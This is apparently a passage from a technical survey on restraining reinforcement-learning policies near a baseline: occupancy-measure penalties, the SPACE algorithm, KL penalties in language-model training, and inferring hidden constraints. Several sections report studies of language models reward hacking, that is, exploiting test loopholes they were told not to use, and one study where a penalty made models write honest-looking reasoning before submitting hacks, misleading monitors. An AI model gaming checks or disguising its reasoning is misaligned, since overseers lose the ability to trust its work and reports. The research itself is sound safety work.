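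Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent for a language model writing a single reply, but they expect them to differ when models use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the whole transcript, different histories never lead to the same state, so the occupancy KL still equals the discounted sum of action-level KLs. The two measures differ if the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a database, because many different transcripts can then lead to the same state.

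Occupancy measures can also understate the risk of brief accidents, because they record shares of time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident that lasts one step at the start of an episode takes up only 1% of discounted time even if it is certain to happen. An occupancy of 0.07%, the chi-squared ceiling for a one-in-a-million event, could therefore mean a 7% chance of such an accident in every episode. Accidents with lasting effects show up much more clearly.

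### A reward that was right under the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why staying near a baseline should help when the reward is wrong. Designers usually have ordinary behaviour in mind when they write a reward. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journeys as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward R̃ an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two have correlation r > 0 over the states and actions the baseline visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline.

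Let G be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the baseline, in standard deviations of the proxy under the baseline. If the policy never visits a state-action pair that the baseline never visits, then its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · ( G − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

where χ² compares the occupancy measures. The proof reuses the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and consider the proxy minus r times the true reward. Its variance under the baseline is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Its average can therefore rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²) when the policy changes, and rearranging gives the bound.

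With r = 0.8, for example, a proxy gain of 0.7 at a chi-squared of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.7 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a chi-squared of 2, the bound would be negative and would no longer guarantee a true gain. The proxy gain G can never exceed √χ², so the guarantee applies only to policies that gain a lot of proxy reward relative to their distance from the baseline. G must be more than 60% of its maximum when r = 0.8, and more than 87% when r = 0.5.

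Multiplying through by constants turns the bound into a training objective, which is to maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²)

where J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. The penalty weight is 0.44σ at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87σ at 0.5, and it falls to zero for a perfect proxy.

Calculating r exactly would require the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. But if a learned reward model's mean squared error on the baseline's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε, so a designer with trusted ratings of that behaviour can estimate r. The theorem also doesn't guarantee progress. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where better policies exist but none of them makes the bound positive. Finally, the bound applies to average true reward,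 so it rules out rare disasters only if the true reward penalises them heavily enough.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, each with a flawed proxy:

- In traffic control, the agent drives some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward favours short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, an agent-controlled car stops on the ramp for good, so traffic on the highway never has to slow down for merging cars.
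- In pandemic mitigation, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose monitoring, the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy favours spending less on insulin.
- In language-model fine-tuning, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth.
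- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered and the proxy pays out.

For the first three, the baseline was a clone of an existing controller or set of strategies. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Restraint | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
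|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action-level chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action level | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action level | 9.17 |
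| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Glucose monitoring provides the clearest evidence for measuring distance between occupancy measures. Policies whose action probabilities stayed close to the baseline's gave slightly less insulin each time, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 weights for the action-level penalties, and none produced a policy that beat the baseline. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence between state-action occupancy measures closed most of the gap between the baseline and a policy trained on the true reward.

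Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered much less than switching from actions to occupancy measures. In glucose monitoring, the first change improved the score by 1.3 and the second by about 25. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid world. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried comparing states alone. This gave the best pandemic score, −10.24 with KL, but in traffic it scored −2.18 with chi-squared, worse than either action-level penalty.

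For the language model, chi-squared's main advantage was stability. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' replies with the baseline's. Across five seeds, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL models had a similar median, 51.5%, but one of them hacked the reward and won only 12%.

These results also use the best penalty weight in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward. A real designer couldn't do that, and the results depend on the weight. In glucose monitoring, state-action chi-squared beat the baseline at weights of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. It scored −93.3 at 0.0025 and −113.3 at 0.05, so too large a weight also hurt the simulated patient.

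### A distance limit with a learned penalty

Nobody can look up an occupancy measure the way one looks up an action probability, because it depends on everything the environment does in response to the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the baseline's. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

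1. Run the current policy and the baseline, and record the state-action pairs that each visits.
2. Train the discriminator to output a high number d(s, a) for pairs typical of the learner and a low number for pairs typical of the baseline. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the learner's pairs.
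4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1) from the proxy reward at each step.
5. Update the policy on the reduced reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

For a KL penalty, step 4 subtracts λd instead. If the learner visits a pair 100 times as often as the baseline does, d is 4.6 but e^d − 1 is 99, so chi-squared discourages unfamiliar behaviour much more strongly than KL does.

A distance limit of this kind is a learned cost. A network trained on examples of acceptable behaviour predicts a number for each state-action pair, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Anwar and colleagues train with their cost network in much the same way. But the discriminator measures how unusual a pair is for the baseline, not whether it breaks a rule. If the learner goes back to the baseline, the discriminator's output returns to zero everywhere, whereas a good cost model would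 still mark the lion's bridge as forbidden.

The designer therefore gives up the main practical advantage of action-level distance, which is that calculating it requires no training. But the discriminator needs only samples from the baseline, not its action probabilities, so in principle the designer could use recordings of a human driver and avoid the imitation step and its problems.

A discriminator can also be wrong, though in the glucose environment Laidlaw and colleagues found that its output closely matched the exact log-ratio. Exponentiating the output magnifies any error, so to keep training stable they had to cap the penalty for any single step and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the cap, training crashed with numerical errors, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the scores.

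Both safeguards have drawbacks for safety. The cap limits the penalty on the most unfamiliar behaviour, where chi-squared is supposed to be strictest, and trimming can discard the rare, extreme values that a disaster would produce. The upper bounds calculated earlier hold for the true divergence, and an estimate with its extremes removed may be well below it.

### Later tests of chi-squared and other divergences

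Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train against the worst case. They consider every reward with correlation r to the proxy and maximise the policy's score under the least favourable one. In the notation above, the guaranteed true gain becomes

r G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This bound is positive exactly when Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is, which is when G is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). The two methods therefore certify the same policies as better than the baseline. But they guarantee different amounts of improvement, so training with them favors different policies. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, the guarantee rises from 0.125 to 0.13 standard deviations.

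Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case rewards than ORPO in five environments. They also report higher average rewards with less variation over a wide range of correlations. The method still relies on an estimate of the occupancy ratio, and they say the accuracy of that estimate is crucial. The correlation provides no information about state-action pairs that the baseline never visits, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad.

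*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proposes adding the KL and chi-squared divergences when training a language model on preferences. The ratio u of new to old probability then solves ln u + u = (a reward term), which always has a positive solution, so the new policy never drops an action entirely, as it can with chi-squared alone. The sum also prevents u from growing exponentially with the reward, which KL alone allows.

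Most other recent experiments swap the two policies in the KL and measure the forward KL, KL(π_B ‖ π), which is large when the learner abandons something the baseline does. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tried to stop language models from losing variety while training on mathematics and database queries. Models trained with the usual KL, or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, improved accuracy both on a single attempt and over several attempts.

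For safety, though, forward KL is a poor substitute. A limit of 0.5 nats lets an event that the baseline never produces reach a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The usual KL or chi-squared would keep that probability at zero. *The Choice of Divergence* doesn't test for harmful behaviour, and Li and colleagues apply the divergence only to questions that the model already answers well, leaving it free to explore on the rest. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) recommends forward KL because it lets a model move into regions where the baseline has little probability. This is useful to a designer who wants new solutions to hard problems, but a designer who wants to prevent new kinds of accident needs a divergence that keeps the model out of those regions.

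Some alternatives to comparing action probabilities do not use occupancy measures. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports less reward hacking and better results with a penalty on the overall distribution of responses than with the usual token-by-token KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the training gradient, which involves no baseline. When both methods were tuned, the gradient penalty did better than KL in most comparisons. With the strongest reward model, where hacking was less common, a KL penalty whose baseline was periodically reset did slightly better than the gradient penalty.

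## Enforcing the distance limit during training

The simplest way to enforce the distance limit is to subtract from the reward a penalty for diverging from the baseline, with a fixed weight. The algorithm can also reduce the weight over time or adjust it to hold the divergence at a set budget. SPACE, the algorithm by Yang and colleagues, instead updates the policy to increase reward, moves it back towards the baseline if it has gone too far, and loosens the limit when training gets worse.

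### Fixed and fading penalties

A fixed penalty takes one line of code and works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. But the designer has to guess its weight, and the three-action example showed how much the result depends on that weight. The penalty also keeps pulling the policy towards the baseline throughout training, so a learner with a poor baseline tends to stay poor.

A common remedy is to reduce the weight gradually during training. If the algorithm multiplies it by 0.95 after every update, less than 1% is left after 100 updates. The baseline guides the learner early on, when it has no experience, and has little influence later. This is a reasonable way to speed up learning but a weak safety measure. As the weight goes to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward action, which in the example is the harmful one. A fading penalty may affect which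 policy training produces, but it sets no limit on that policy, so the designer needs a separate cost limit.

Yang and colleagues compare SPACE with the fixed and fading penalties, combining each penalty with two existing algorithms that enforce a cost limit, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a later version based on projection (PCPO). Their printed formulas seem to contain two mistakes. The formula for the fixed penalty adds the gradient of the divergence to the reward gradient, which would reward the learner for moving away from the baseline. The formula for the fading penalty replaces the weight λ with λ^β after each update, where β is between 0 and 1, but λ starts at 1, so it would never change. The code presumably differs from the formulas, since the divergence fell during the driving task under the fixed penalty. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to guess the fading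 schedule.

### A hard budget

The designer can instead set the largest acceptable divergence and let a Lagrange multiplier adjust the weight, as with a cost limit. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out that this is equivalent to choosing the right fixed weight. The equivalence relies on the problem being convex, which it is when optimizing over probability distributions but not when optimizing over a neural network's parameters.

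They also work out how much reward a budget can buy. The formula for the best policy gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_B(a)) + β log Z. Average this under π, subtract its average under π_B, and log Z cancels:

E_π[r] − E_{π_B}[r] = β · [ KL(π ‖ π_B) + KL(π_B ‖ π) ]

In the three-action example with a weight of 0.5, the two divergences are 0.92 and 0.53 nats. Half their sum is about 0.72, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.11 to 0.83. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate this gain before training, using only samples from the baseline.

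They then measured how close real methods come to the maximum on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N, which draws N replies from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest reward, nearly reached it. Three popular training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short, which means that much of their divergence came from changes that did little to increase reward. A distance limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the total divergence.

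In the same work, the harm from a flawed reward grows exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β. If the reward model overrates a reply by 1, the best policy multiplies that reply's odds by 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### How SPACE updates the policy

SPACE stands for Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration. Each update has three steps:

1. Reward step. Among policies whose average KL from the current policy is at most δ, find the one with the highest expected reward advantage.
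2. Projection towards the baseline. If the predicted total divergence from the baseline exceeds h_D, move to the nearest policy that meets the limit.
3. Projection onto the cost limit. If the predicted total cost exceeds h_C, move to the nearest policy that meets that limit.

The limit δ keeps each policy near the previous one, so that estimates made with the old policy's data remain roughly valid, but it doesn't keep the learner near the baseline, which is the purpose of h_D. For example, if the policy is a bell curve of fixed width and a thousand steps of 0.0001 nats each shift it in the same direction, the last policy is 100 nats from the first, because the divergence grows with the square of the total shift.

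Solving the three steps exactly is impractical for a neural network, so SPACE approximates them. Let θ be the policy's parameters, and let g, a and c be the gradients of expected reward, divergence from the baseline and cost. Let b = J_D − h_D and d = J_C − h_C, which are negative when there is room to spare. The matrix F describes how quickly the policy changes as the parameters change: a small move Δ produces a KL of about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Finally, L defines "nearest" in the projections. It is either F, for distance in KL, or the identity matrix, for ordinary distance between parameters. The printed update is

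θ_new = θ + u F⁻¹g − [ (u aᵀF⁻¹g + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a) ]⁺ L⁻¹a − [ (u cᵀF⁻¹g + d) / (cᵀL⁻¹c) ]⁺ L⁻¹c

where u = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) and [x]⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term is the reward step, and the last two are corrections for distance and cost.

### A worked update

In this example, a policy has two parameters, both currently 0, and F and L are the identity. The other values are g = (1, 0), δ = 0.02, a = (1, 1), b = −0.1, c = (1, −2) and d = −0.1. Divergence and cost can therefore each rise by at most 0.10.

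The reward step has length u = √0.04 = 0.2 and ends at (0.20, 0). Divergence has risen by 0.20, which is 0.10 too much. Since aᵀa = 2, the projection subtracts 0.05 times a and reaches (0.15, −0.05). Cost has now risen by 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is 0.15 too much. Since cᵀc = 5, the last projection subtracts 0.03 times c and ends at (0.12, 0.01).

| Point | Parameters | Rise in reward | Rise in divergence (limit 0.10) | Rise in cost (limit 0.10) |
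|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the reward step | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After projection towards the baseline | (0.15, −0.05) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| After projection onto the cost limit | (0.12, 0.01) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Printed formula | (0.13, −0.01) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Nearest point within both limits | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The three steps end within the cost limit but slightly outside the distance limit, because the last projection partly undoes the one before it. Putting the cost limit first is reasonable for a safety method. However, the formula as printed gives a result outside both limits.

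The difference arises because Yang and colleagues save computation by calculating the cost correction from the point after the reward step, (0.20, 0), instead of the point after the projection towards the baseline (Appendix C). The excess cost at (0.20, 0) is 0.10, so the formula subtracts 0.02 times c, but it needed to subtract 0.03 times c because the projection towards the baseline added cost.

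The two versions agree when moving towards the baseline leaves cost unchanged. When that move lowers cost, the printed formula corrects too much, which is safe but wasteful. It corrects too little when the move raises cost, which happens with an unsafe baseline, the case SPACE was designed for. The exact correction needs just one more inner product, cᵀL⁻¹a, because the algorithm has already calculated L⁻¹a. The mistake may do little lasting damage in training, because the next update would include a correction for the excess cost, but a single update can break even the linearised cost limit.

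### When and how far the limit widens

SPACE starts with a small h_D. After each update it checks whether cost has gone up or reward has gone down since the previous policy. If either has happened, it widens the distance limit:

h_D ← h_D + v (J_C − h_C)²

Yang and colleagues set the constant v to 10. If the cost is 7, the cost limit is 5 and h_D is 5, the new h_D is 5 + 10 × (7 − 5)² = 45. The reasoning is that rising cost suggests the baseline is pulling the learner into unsafe behaviour, and falling reward suggests it is holding the learner back.

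The rule has some odd consequences. Because it squares the difference between a policy's cost and the cost limit, h_D grows by 40 whether the cost is 3 or 7. If the cost is exactly at the limit, h_D doesn't grow at all, even if the policy's reward has collapsed. h_D also never shrinks, so adjusting it can't have caused the steady fall in divergence that Yang and colleagues credit to its "intelligent" adjustment in their traffic tasks. Once h_D is well above the actual divergence, the second step does nothing and SPACE becomes PCPO, which might be why they found that the value of v hardly mattered.

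### What the proofs cover

According to a lemma in the paper, if h_D grows by at least some constant times the squared cost gap, the region around the baseline is sure to contain a policy that meets the cost limit. The proof doesn't establish this. It uses a bound from constrained policy optimisation to show that the KL divergence of a policy exactly on the cost limit from the current policy is at least a constant times the squared gap. The proof would need an upper bound on this divergence to guarantee that the region contains a safe policy, but it gives only a lower bound.

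One round of widening may not raise h_D enough for the policy to meet the cost limit. Suppose there is a single decision, the baseline takes the only safe action once in a billion times, every other action costs 1, and the cost limit is 0.01. For a policy that behaves like the baseline, the rule widens h_D from 5 to 14.8, but the nearest policy that meets the cost limit is 20.5 nats from the baseline. Further rounds would widen h_D to that distance, provided that cost keeps rising or reward keeps falling.

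The widening isn't always necessary either, because if the baseline is safe, a region of any size around it contains a safe policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and cost advantages of up to 1, the constant in the proof is about five billionths, compared with the 10 used in practice. The rule is best read as a heuristic, and Yang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the region will grow enough to include the best policy.

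They also prove that SPACE converges. After a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², it reaches a point where no small move within the two limits would improve reward by more than about ε. This result is local, and it assumes that the parameters satisfying each limit form a fixed, bounded, convex set. Convexity means that any mixture of two acceptable settings is also acceptable, which isn't true of neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the policy unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped parameters usually gives a different policy, which may well be unsafe. The theorem also requires a particular step size at every update, whereas the experiments kept δ fixed. Yang and colleagues concede that assuming bounded sets is too strong in practice.

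### Results on seven combinations of task and agent

SPACE was tested on five tasks. Two of these were run with both a point mass and a simulated four-legged "ant", making seven combinations of task and agent, each run with five random seeds.

| Task | Reward | Cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Collecting red apples | 0.5 (point), 0.2 (ant) |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Leaving a narrower safe strip | 5 |
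| Traffic grid | High vehicle speeds | Traffic lights red for over 7 seconds | 0 |
| Traffic bottleneck | Vehicles getting through | Human drivers stuck at low speed for over 10 seconds | 0 |
| Car racing | Covering the track | Using the brakes | 5 |

For most tasks, the baselines came from a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. Some had almost no cost, and some broke the limit. The car racing baseline came from 20 minutes of play by a person who was told to stay in the lane but didn't know that braking carried a cost. It scored only about 5 and didn't solve the task.

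Overall, Yang and colleagues report that SPACE earned 40% more reward with ten times fewer violations than the competing methods. In the traffic and racing tasks, SPACE was the only algorithm to meet every cost limit, and it met them at least twice as fast as the others. In car racing, it had a third as many violations as PCPO by the time both reached a reward of 40. On the traffic grid, it ended with less reward than the other methods, but they were exceeding the cost limit.

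SPACE met the cost limits in the gather and circle tasks even when the baseline was unsafe. The unsafe baseline earned more reward than the safe one and sped up learning at first, but the safe baseline helped more later. Although the formal definitions discount cost and divergence, these experiments discounted neither, so late departures from the baseline counted as much as early ones.

Widening the limit helped most in the ant circle task, where the baseline was far from the best policy. SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward there as a version with a fixed h_D. In the point gather task, widening made no difference. Starting h_D at 1, 5 or 25 gave similar average results, but in car racing the reward varied six times as much between runs when h_D started at 1 as when it started at 25.

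The evidence against fading penalties is weaker than the headline result suggests. According to an appendix, fading penalties did about as well as SPACE or slightly better on both reward and cost in the point and ant tasks, which make up four of the seven combinations. SPACE's clear advantage over fading penalties comes from the traffic and racing tasks. SPACE also started with baselines that were already trained, and in the bottleneck task the baseline was PCPO's finished policy. The comparison with PCPO appears to leave out any violations caused by this earlier training.

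### The KL penalty in language models

Language-model training mostly uses the fixed penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. People compare only replies from an early version of the language model. According to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the KL penalty was originally meant to keep the policy producing the kinds of reply for which the reward model is reliable.

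*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the reward model scores only the finished reply and the penalty applies at every token.

With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most common in this early work, the penalty is part of the reward, so the model learns to avoid choices that lead to large penalties later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, notes that these penalties add up over the reply and so may discourage long replies.

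DeepSeek used a different algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a critic. GRPO adds the KL term for each token directly to the training loss instead of including it in the reward.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that this changes what the model learns. Suppose two opening words are equally likely under the baseline. After one, the model continues as the baseline would, and after the other, it writes something that diverges from the baseline by 5 nats. PPO's version gives the second opening less reward, but GRPO's version doesn't penalize the opening word because it matches the baseline, so the KL term acts only on the words that follow. The paper fixes this by penalizing each token for the divergence still to come.

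### Why some recipes drop it

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open-source recipe, argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so there's no point in restraining it. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, adds that the model drifts a long way even with the penalty, and that storing and running a second copy of the model takes a lot of memory and compute.

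Drift from the baseline is a good reason to drop the penalty if the aim is capability, but that doesn't make the drift safe. A better safety argument is that these recipes replace the learned reward model with a check on the final answer, so the policy has no reward model to exploit. DAPO, for example, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The argument holds as long as the check has no loopholes, which is a strong assumption for programming tasks.

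Removing the penalty can also make the model lose some of its other skills. *APO* (2025), which trains models that handle both images and text, found that models trained without the penalty reasoned better but did worse on general benchmarks. As a compromise, *APO* weakens the penalty only for correct answers to difficult questions.

Developers still differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without one when the reward is rule-based, and Kimi among those that keep one for stability. The developers of the leading proprietary models have not made their practice public.

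Other methods keep the penalty but move the baseline. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and halted learning, so it periodically replaces the baseline with a recent copy of the model. DeepSeek did the same. Replacing the baseline removes any strict limit on distance from the original baseline. Each round multiplies the current baseline's probabilities by exp(r/β), so i rounds produce the same best policy as a single round with weight β/i. In the three-action example, four rounds at a weight of 2 are equivalent to one at 0.5, and the harmful action's probability rises from 2.5% to 26%, even though the penalty weight stays at 2 throughout.

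### Reward hacking with and without the penalty

Several studies from 2026 suggest that commonly used KL weights don't prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to maximize its score from a judge model that doesn't reason before scoring, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge indicated that all the resulting models hacked the reward to a similar extent.

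Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found much the same with programming problems. They trained four open models on problems too hard for the models to solve honestly, in an environment with three known loopholes. They described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. With KL weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, the models still learned to use them in most runs.

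Suppose the baseline would use a loophole once in a million attempts. A policy that always uses it is 13.8 nats from the baseline. At a weight of 0.02, the penalty for that distance is 0.28, while passing the tests earned a reward of 4. The comparison is rough because GRPO-style training rescales rewards. A baseline that has just read a description of the loophole probably uses it far more often than once in a million attempts, which would make the penalty even smaller.

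The penalty's one effect was to make the models' reasoning more misleading. A follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026), compared the models' written reasoning with what they then did. Without a KL penalty, Olmo-3-32B usually discussed the loophole before using it. With a weight of 0.02, it was more likely to reason as if trying to solve the problem honestly and then submit the hack, and this happened with all three random seeds. Qwen-2.5-32B often did the same even without the penalty, and nearly always did with it.

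Their explanation is that the models can write these simple hacks without reasoning about them first. Reasoning about a hack therefore earns no extra reward, and it differs from the baseline's reasoning, so the penalty removes it. The hack remains because its reward far exceeds its penalty. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would then see what looks like a sincere attempt. If the model had to reason carefully to find the loophole, the reward would presumably keep that reasoning in the text.

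Applying the penalty only to the submitted code, rather than the reasoning, roughly halved the mismatch. Adding a small extra penalty whenever a judge model detected a mismatch removed most of it, although training a model against its own monitor is risky. Oddly, the models that reasoned openly about hacking also misbehaved more on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues call the work preliminary. Every problem had the same three loopholes, which made them easy to learn without reasoning about them.

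### When the baseline's habits help

The formula for the best policy helps explain why results with KL differ so much. If two replies earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the baseline. Suppose a checker accepts both honest solutions and hacks, and 5% of the baseline's accepted replies are hacks. The best policy under a KL penalty gets more replies accepted, but 5% of those are still hacks, whatever the penalty's weight.

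Whether it helps to keep the baseline's share of hacks depends on what training would do without the penalty. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the share of hacks after training without the penalty ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on one parameter of the set-up. At one setting, training alone reduced hacking, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 undid that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. At the settings where the share of hacks reached 100%, keeping the baseline's share would have been a large improvement.

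The experiments with gradient regularisation show a similar split. Small Qwen 2.5 models were trained on school mathematics problems, with either a rule that checks the answer or another small language model as judge. The table shows the percentage of test questions the trained models answered correctly.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
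| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a reliable rule set the reward, the KL penalty only hindered training. With a judge that the model could fool, the larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when trained without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this drop. So the penalty can help against some kinds of reward hacking, despite the negative results above. These studies use different tasks, models and weights, and nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

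### Restricting the direction of training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but treats all directions alike. Its method holds back updates where the reward model seems unreliable. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this method reached a higher true reward than a KL penalty did at any weight tried.

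Gradient regularisation assumes that hacks tend to occur at sharp peaks in the reward. A judge may score one strange arrangement of brackets highly and anything slightly different poorly, whereas a good answer usually stays good after small changes. The method therefore penalises the squared length of the training gradient, which is large on steep slopes. It applies the penalty by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, calculating the gradient again and using the difference between the two.

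Periodically moving the baseline seems to have a related effect. On the summarisation task, it raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. No smaller fixed weight matched this, although according to the formula one should. The suggested reason is that training settles on a flatter part of the reward before each move. The theory behind this assumes continuous actions, and it offers no protection when a wrong answer lies on a broad, flat part of the reward.

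Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found a case where gradient regularisation fails. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured true reward on versions without the loophole. Their method has three stages:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples.
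2. For each weight matrix, find the few directions in which this training changed the model's outputs most.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions.

With ordinary training, true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. Gradient regularisation slowed the decline, but true reward still ended at zero. With five trusted directions, true reward was still 0.529 after two passes. All these runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, so a weak penalty wasn't enough on its own to prevent the decline.

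Like SPACE, this method uses a projection, but it restricts the update to directions derived from clean data and sets no limit on distance along them. The peak true reward was as high as with the other methods, so the model was still learning even with most of the gradient discarded. This suggests that the method does not reduce hacking only by slowing all learning. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole. The method also needs clean examples of the task, which the designer may not have.

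None of these methods changes the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for correcting the reward first. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) correct the reward during training. From time to time, a language model reads the policy's recent replies and lists bad habits that the reward model appears to encourage. A judge model checks every new reply for those habits and deducts points. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but quality on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and produced better final models. The gains remained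 even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

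## Learning a cost model from the baseline's own behaviour

The expert who avoided the lion's bridge took a longer route than the reward alone could explain, which was evidence of a hidden rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses such evidence to train a cost model from recordings of the baseline, which is usually a demonstrator who obeys an unknown rule.

### Why nobody took the tunnel

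Suppose a fuel lorry can reach its depot through a tunnel, along a ring road or through some villages. The reward covers only time and fuel, and is 10 for the tunnel, 8 for the ring road and 5 for the villages. The designer has recordings of five trips, all on the ring road, and wants to know whether there is a rule against the tunnel.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the set of constraints that makes a demonstrator's recorded trajectories most probable. They assume that the demonstrator chooses each permitted trajectory with probability proportional to e^reward, so it usually picks high-reward trajectories but not always. A constraint rules out some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more probable.

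With no bans, the ring road has probability e^8/(e^10 + e^8 + e^5), or 0.119, and five such trips in a row have probability 0.119^5. The table compares the possible explanations. The last column is the KL divergence of the recorded trips from the predicted ones.

| Banned routes | Probability of the ring road on one trip | Likelihood of all five trips | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
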